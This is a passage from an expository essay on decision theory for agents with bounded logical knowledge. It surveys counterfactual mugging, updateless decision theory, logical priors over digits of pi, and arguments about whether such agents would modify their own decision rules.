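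The theory also applies to a choice that a logically omniscient agent cannot resolve. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain 0.5 here, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent that always picks the better option would know its choice in advance. If it knew it would take the 0.5, the other option would be worth 1, so it would take that instead. If it knew it would take the other option, that option would be worth nothing, so it would take the 0.5. The bounded agent learns that the certain option pays 0.5 and that the other pays nothing whenever it tries it.

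The list of methods partly serves as a prior, since the agent can learn only from methods on the list. But the agent doesn't need credences about which method is best. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could also make the agent's beliefs more coherent over time, as logical induction does.

The guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent can choose badly for a billion rounds and still meet the criterion. Russell's *bounded optimality* is stricter, because it requires the best program that a given machine can run. That program is hard to find, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues have a general recipe for building their agents. Their criterion covers only the reward in the current round, not the effect of a choice on later ones. It also requires the agent to keep testing any method whose forecasts stay above its own estimates, which would be reckless if one of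 those methods recommended eating unknown mushrooms. The theory doesn't help an agent that has to choose between $5.50 and the bet on X only once, with no similar choices to learn from. That agent has to rely on a repair, a rule of thumb or more thought.

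## Which of its belief states should an agent's plans be judged by?

In the umbrella example, the plan that looked best before the agent read the barometer still looked best afterwards. The best plan can change after an observation when somebody rewards an agent for what it *would* have done in other circumstances. The agent then has to choose which of its belief states to plan by. A single prior would be an obvious choice, but an agent with only a series of belief states has no such obvious choice.

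### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). Omega, a being that never lies and can predict exactly what you would do, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

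Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying just costs you $100.

In this game, the reward after heads depends on what the agent would choose after tails, unlike the umbrella case, where what the agent got when the barometer fell did not depend on what it would have done if the barometer had been steady. Even a coherent agent that conditionalizes perfectly will therefore disagree with its earlier self. If it had known about the game in advance, it would have signed a contract that fined it $1,000 for refusing to pay. An updateless agent pays without a contract, because it does whatever it would have wanted to commit to.

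Threats have a similar structure. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, mention nuclear deterrence, where a threat to retaliate prevents an attack only if the other side believes it. Once the attack has happened, retaliating leaves the retaliator worse off and no longer deters anything.

A reader of Nesov's post suggested a similar case involving a friend. A company has two $100 raffle tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would feel they owe Bob $100. But Bob may do you other favours, so this feeling is only weak evidence about what to do when a stranger asks for money once and never returns.

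The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay are certain to gain $9,900, and people who always refuse get nothing. In Nesov's version, though, someone who pays after tails ends up poorer.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 50% in the calculation comes from. In Nesov's story, you learn the rules and the result at the same time, so you were never in a belief state that included the rules and gave heads 50%. To get one, you have to remove the result from your present beliefs. This is easy for a coin, because everything else you know fits heads as well as tails.

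### A digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks you for $100 because a certain distant digit is odd. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you would pay when it is odd. At first, your credence that the digit is even is 50%. A quick but fallible check lowers it to 0.5%, and a full calculation lowers it to zero.

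| Belief state | Credence in "even" | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before any calculation | 50% | $4,950 |
| After the quick check | 0.5% | −$49.50 |
| After the full calculation | 0% | −$100 |

The policy breaks even at a credence of 1 in 101, or just under 1%, so the agent can't judge it until it chooses which belief state to use. A coherent prior doesn't support paying either, because a coherent agent is certain from the start that the digit is odd. Only an agent that isn't logically omniscient can have the 50% credence that makes paying attractive.

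It isn't obvious that this game makes sense. As a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* objects, if the digit is really even, Omega has to work out what you would do after verifying that it is odd, and no correct verification could show that. Omega could instead work out what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was odd. But then you can do better by checking:

| Policy when told "odd" | If the digit is even | If the digit is odd | Value at 50% |
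|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Check, and pay unless it really is odd | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

If the digit is even, Omega simulates you being told that it is odd. The simulated you calculates the digit, finds that it is even and pays, so you get the reward. If the digit is odd, you learn this from your calculation and keep your $100. In this version, relying on the calculation is the best plan even when judged by your earliest belief state. The belief states conflict only if Omega's reward depends on what you would do after a calculation that came out odd, for instance if Omega gives the simulated you a false result. The arguments below concern this harder version.

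### Judging by the earliest state

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent picks the response to each possible observation that has the highest expected utility according to its prior, and it still uses that prior after making the observation. It can respond differently to different observations, as in the umbrella plan.

Dai soon found a flaw in this version, now called UDT 1.0. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has to press a red or a green button in each of two rounds. After the first press, somebody erases the agent's memory of it and tells the agent that this is the second round. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% confident that it presses red in the other round, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red and can end up with $5 instead of $10.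 In 2010 Dai fixed this with UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once.

Dai also applied the idea to mathematics, so that the agent would keep using its early credences about digits of pi. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives a reason one might accept this. Suppose an AI can't calculate the digit but has to write a program that can, which will play in its place. The AI only needs to decide whether the program should pay. With a credence of 50% in each answer, this is like being offered a bet that wins $10,000 or loses $100, so the AI writes a program that pays even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that never wants to replace itself with a different program would therefore also have to pay when it knows the digit.

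*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests a compromise. The agent would inherit a "logical prior" from creators who couldn't calculate the digit, and would use it in the mugging. If offered an ordinary bet on the same digit, it would calculate the digit first. This keeps calculation useful, but the agent has to know which kind of offer it faces, and somebody has to specify what the inherited prior contains.

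### Locking in early mistakes

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth objects that an agent like Dai's might follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. An ordinary agent with a poor prior can often recover as evidence comes in. An updateless agent also learns, but it keeps judging its policies by the credences it had before learning.

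Wyeth also asks how far back the agent should go. Some of the theory's supporters would go back to before the agent existed, since others may have predicted its behaviour when deciding whether to build it, but at that point there was no agent to know anything. If we start later, when the agent knows some basic facts, it could make its commitments then. According to Wyeth, it doesn't because a bounded agent can't think through every useful commitment at once, so it has to work out later what it should have committed to.

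Wyeth proposes instead that the agent make commitments as it goes along, using everything it knows at the time. It would bind itself to pay if it thought about Omega's game while its credence in "even" was 50%, but would refuse if it first heard of the game after the quick check. This avoids reconstructing old belief states, but the result depends on when the agent happens to think of a problem. He admits that an agent free to rewrite itself might also start doing so immediately, when it knows almost nothing.

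By contrast, time-slice rationality holds that only an agent's present state matters, which suggests judging its plans by its latest belief state. The agent then refuses to pay Omega in both games, unless it has already bound itself to do so.

### Commitment or learning

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on applying UDT to mathematics, argues that agents face a trade-off. An agent that lets its choices depend on a digit of pi can do better wherever knowing the digit is useful, but it gives up the benefits of a policy that ignores the digit, such as the expected $4,950. The same trade-off arises for every other fact it might learn.

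Yudkowsky replies that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. It can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this but points out that the earlier self still has to decide which facts should affect which choices. The agent can't learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

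The problem is more serious when agents deal with one another. In Chicken, thinking about the other driver might reveal that he has already committed to going straight, which would be a reason to give way. Each driver may therefore prefer to commit before thinking much, and if both do so, they crash. A bad early belief state is especially dangerous here, since an agent relying on it may decide to stop improving its beliefs.

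### Paying for a while

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* tests UDT with a mugging that never ends. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega returns every week to ask you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for each week in which you would have given it $100 after tails. Calculated from before the toss, paying is the better policy every week, so an agent that follows UDT pays forever. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

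Demski later found another example more persuasive. Suppose your prior gives 50% to being on Earth and 50% to being in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse to pay Omega on Earth. Paying is worth half of $4,950, or $2,475. If the lizards' reward is $6,000, refusing is worth $3,000. So under UDT you should refuse, however long you have lived on Earth without seeing a lizard. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many kinds of world, and a broad prior may contain many strange worlds like this one. Demski grants that some may cancel out, with one world rewarding what another punishes, but doubts that all will.

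He considers one remedy, a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent judges its policies by an old belief state but keeps moving to later ones, so every observation eventually counts. For example, it might always use the belief state from halfway through its life so far. If it learns the result of a coin toss in week 10, it ignores the result until week 20, so it pays Omega ten times and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because it always uses a belief state from before the latest toss.

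Demski himself raises the objection that an agent like this will want to change its rule. Before the toss, each payment it plans to make adds $4,950 to the policy's expected value, so it would rather commit to paying for longer. He answers that this matters only if the agent should trust its early credences. Suppose we want a machine to act on our prior, but we have two candidates and can't tell which is ours. We would want the machine to find out which is right rather than average them forever. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to endorse.

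This is a good reason not to treat the first belief state as final, but it doesn't determine how quickly the agent should move on from it. Demski doesn't claim that Eventual Learning is a requirement of rationality. He also sketches an alternative based on bargaining between possibilities, in which the agent might make a limited number of payments in the tails world for the benefit of the heads world.

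### Revising the prior but not updating it

Macé and colleagues let the agent replace its prior when it thinks of a new possibility, but not when it merely observes something. In Alice's game of Chicken, a normal opponent swerves if he predicts that she won't, but a "crazy" one goes straight whatever she does. Suppose she gets 1 if only her opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. She first thinks that her opponent might be crazy when she sees him going straight, and she asks what credence she should have given that possibility at the start.

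| Policy on seeing the opponent go straight | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent | Value if 10% are crazy | Value if 30% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 1 | −10 | −0.1 | −2.3 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice settles on 30%, she drops her old commitment and swerves. If she settles on 10%, she keeps it and crashes. She can tell that her opponent is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved by now, but she goes straight anyway because that is the better policy overall. The proposal protects her from having overlooked a possibility, but it still has the usual drawback of updateless choice.

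If Alice assigns a 30% chance to her opponent being crazy, a normal opponent can also exploit her by going straight, so that she thinks of crazy opponents and swerves. She then gets −1 instead of 1. She could prevent this by sticking to her old plan whenever changing it would let someone exploit her, but she would then crash into opponents who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues prefer the policy that leaves her exploitable, because its expected payoff under her revised prior is −1, compared with −2.3 for sticking to the old plan.

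A critic replied that agents might now race to do crazy things to change one another's priors. Macé and colleagues answer that Alice would have wanted to swerve had she thought of crazy opponents from the start, so she is no worse off than an agent that had been fully aware. This answer defends her choice but does not remove the incentive to race. The proposal also needs a way to choose a prior for each new set of possibilities, which Macé and colleagues leave open.

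### Observations and calculations

Another option is to update on calculations but not on observations. The agent would pay when Omega uses a coin, but would refuse in the harder digit game once its check made "even" sufficiently unlikely. A major advantage is that the agent never has to act on mathematics it now knows to be wrong. It also has less reason to commit before thinking. The drawback is that the agent sometimes gives up a policy it valued before calculating, although it could still commit in advance to a policy for games it foresees.

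Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. An agent that works out a digit of pi in its head is presumably calculating, but if it reads the digit from a calculator's display, it learns the result of a calculation by observing a machine. A bounded agent gets much of its mathematics this way. The rule could classify information by subject, so that anything about digits of pi counts as mathematics whatever its source, but many real questions have both mathematical and empirical parts. For example, whether a bridge will hold depends on both the strength of the steel and the engineer's arithmetic.

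### Would an updateless agent keep its rule?

Agents that update have a reason to bind or rewrite themselves before they meet Omega. Updateless agents are supposed to have no such reason, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof of this before 2025. They sketch three results about when a UDT agent would not strictly prefer to modify itself.

The result for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, needs only the fairness assumption that the agent's expected utility depends on what it does, not on how it comes to do it. Suppose a robot could rewire itself so that it will pay Omega. It could also pretend to rewire itself and then pay anyway. These two policies look the same from outside, so by the fairness assumption they are equally good. The same argument applies to any other self-modification, so none is strictly better than keeping the original decision rule.

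Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes every decision in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later decision. They want results that follow what they call the Vingean principle, which allows for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do. UDT 1.0 is a better candidate, since it chooses one response at a time. Their first result for it assumes the agent never gets stuck as it did with the red button. They concede this comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

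Their last result has the agent reason about its own rule. It needs five assumptions:

- **Limited changes:** each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't force further self-modifications.
- **Fairness:** forcing a response is worth exactly as much as being going to respond that way anyway.
- **Self-knowledge:** the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will produce.
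- **Coordination:** the agent is certain that the response its rule will choose for the other observation also belongs to the best pair of responses.
- **Faith in its own choices:** when considering such a pair, the agent expects "whatever my calculation finds best" to do at least as well as the best response it could name now.

The proof compares forcing a later response with leaving it to the rule. A forced response can't be better than the best available one, and the agent expects its rule to find a response at least that good, so it gains nothing by forcing one.

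The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A bounded agent often can't know this, because it may fail to find the best move. Fairness is also open to doubt. A person could program a machine to make a certain choice in a thousand years, or leave it to decide for itself. Another machine might predict the programmed choice and the free decision in different ways, even if both lead to the same action.

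All three results concern an agent that judges its options by a single probability distribution, its prior. They show, under their assumptions, that such an agent has no reason to abandon updateless choice. They don't establish which belief state an agent should treat as its prior if it has only a series of partly coherent ones.

### Would a better prior avoid the trouble?

Defenders of UDT can blame these failures on bad priors. A reasonable prior would give Lizard World a tiny probability. Ordinary Bayesian agents need good priors too, since an agent confident that it will be rewarded after death for never eating apples may never eat one. Wyeth suggests that someone might construct a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is competent.

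A good prior can also tell an agent to rely on what it learns. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias. With the stakes used above, suppose that every bias is equally likely at first, and that Omega shows you 199 practice tosses, all tails. The probability that the next toss is heads is now 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Should you pay if it lands tails? This depends on how Omega decides whether to reward you after heads:

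- If Omega considers only what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw, paying is worth about −$50, so you should refuse.
- If Omega considers what you would do after every series of practice tosses you might have seen, and rewards you with the probability that you would pay, you should pay whatever the tosses showed.

An updateless agent therefore uses the evidence in one case and ignores it in the other, and both choices are right according to its prior. If it could treat calculations like practice tosses, it would rely on its quick check of the digit unless it had a good reason not to.

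But this reply works only if an agent that is uncertain about logic has a good prior over the results of its own calculations before it has done any of them. Demski and colleagues call the "prior" of such an agent "terrible". In logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' method of assigning credences to unproved claims, an agent's credences become more coherent as it calculates. Its early credences can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to improve them.

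To plan for every result of further thought, the agent also needs credences about which belief state it will be in tomorrow. It doesn't have them, because on any day it has credences in only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all of tomorrow's credences is far longer than any of today's.

Demski and colleagues describe Sam Eisenstat's proposed way around this. The agent is also given credences in these very long sentences, and those credences must satisfy both the martingale property and a form of Reflection that applies to whole lists of credences. The next day, the agent can treat its new belief state as the result of conditionalizing on the list.

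This resembles the added events that can make almost any change of credence look like conditionalization, but it is stricter because the agent must have credences in the possible lists beforehand. An agent could still meet the conditions by being certain that its credences will never change, even though it would then have given probability zero to every change that does occur. Demski and colleagues conclude that further conditions are needed. They conjecture, without proof, that some version of these would make UDT workable for such agents.

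### Do the belief states need to agree?

Demski has since offered a different argument for updateless choice. One could say that paying is part of the best policy, while refusing is the best act for someone who already knows the result. Demski thinks we should instead judge a rule as its designer would, by putting an agent that follows it into the whole situation and seeing how well it does on average. Agents that pay Omega do better by this test.

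The test is fair only if the credences we give the agent match what really happens to agents that follow its rule. Demski calls this calibration. He accepts that real agents often lack it, and thinks a theory of learning should eventually replace this requirement. He also accepts the drawback that UDT needs a prior in addition to the agent's present belief state, which is all that ordinary decision theories need. Somebody then has to decide which mathematical truths the prior already includes, as in the case of the digit of pi. One possible answer is that the agent keeps a prior alongside its present credences and revises both.

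He also argues that a shared purpose makes many decisions the work of one agent, as an animal's heart and teeth serve the same life. Good advice should not set these decisions against each other. But they can share a purpose without sharing credences. Suppose an agent cares only about the world that turns out to be real. The result of the coin toss then helps determine what it cares about, so it can refuse Omega without working against its earlier self. An agent updates on everything if it treats every fact this way, and is fully updateless if it treats none this way.

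Demski hasn't worked out the details, but the idea suits an agent without a single prior, because it doesn't require the agent's belief states to come from one distribution. Whether the agent should pay then depends partly on what it cares about. It might well care about how things would have gone if the coin had landed heads, but it is harder to see why it should give up $100 for the sake of a world where an odd digit of pi is even.
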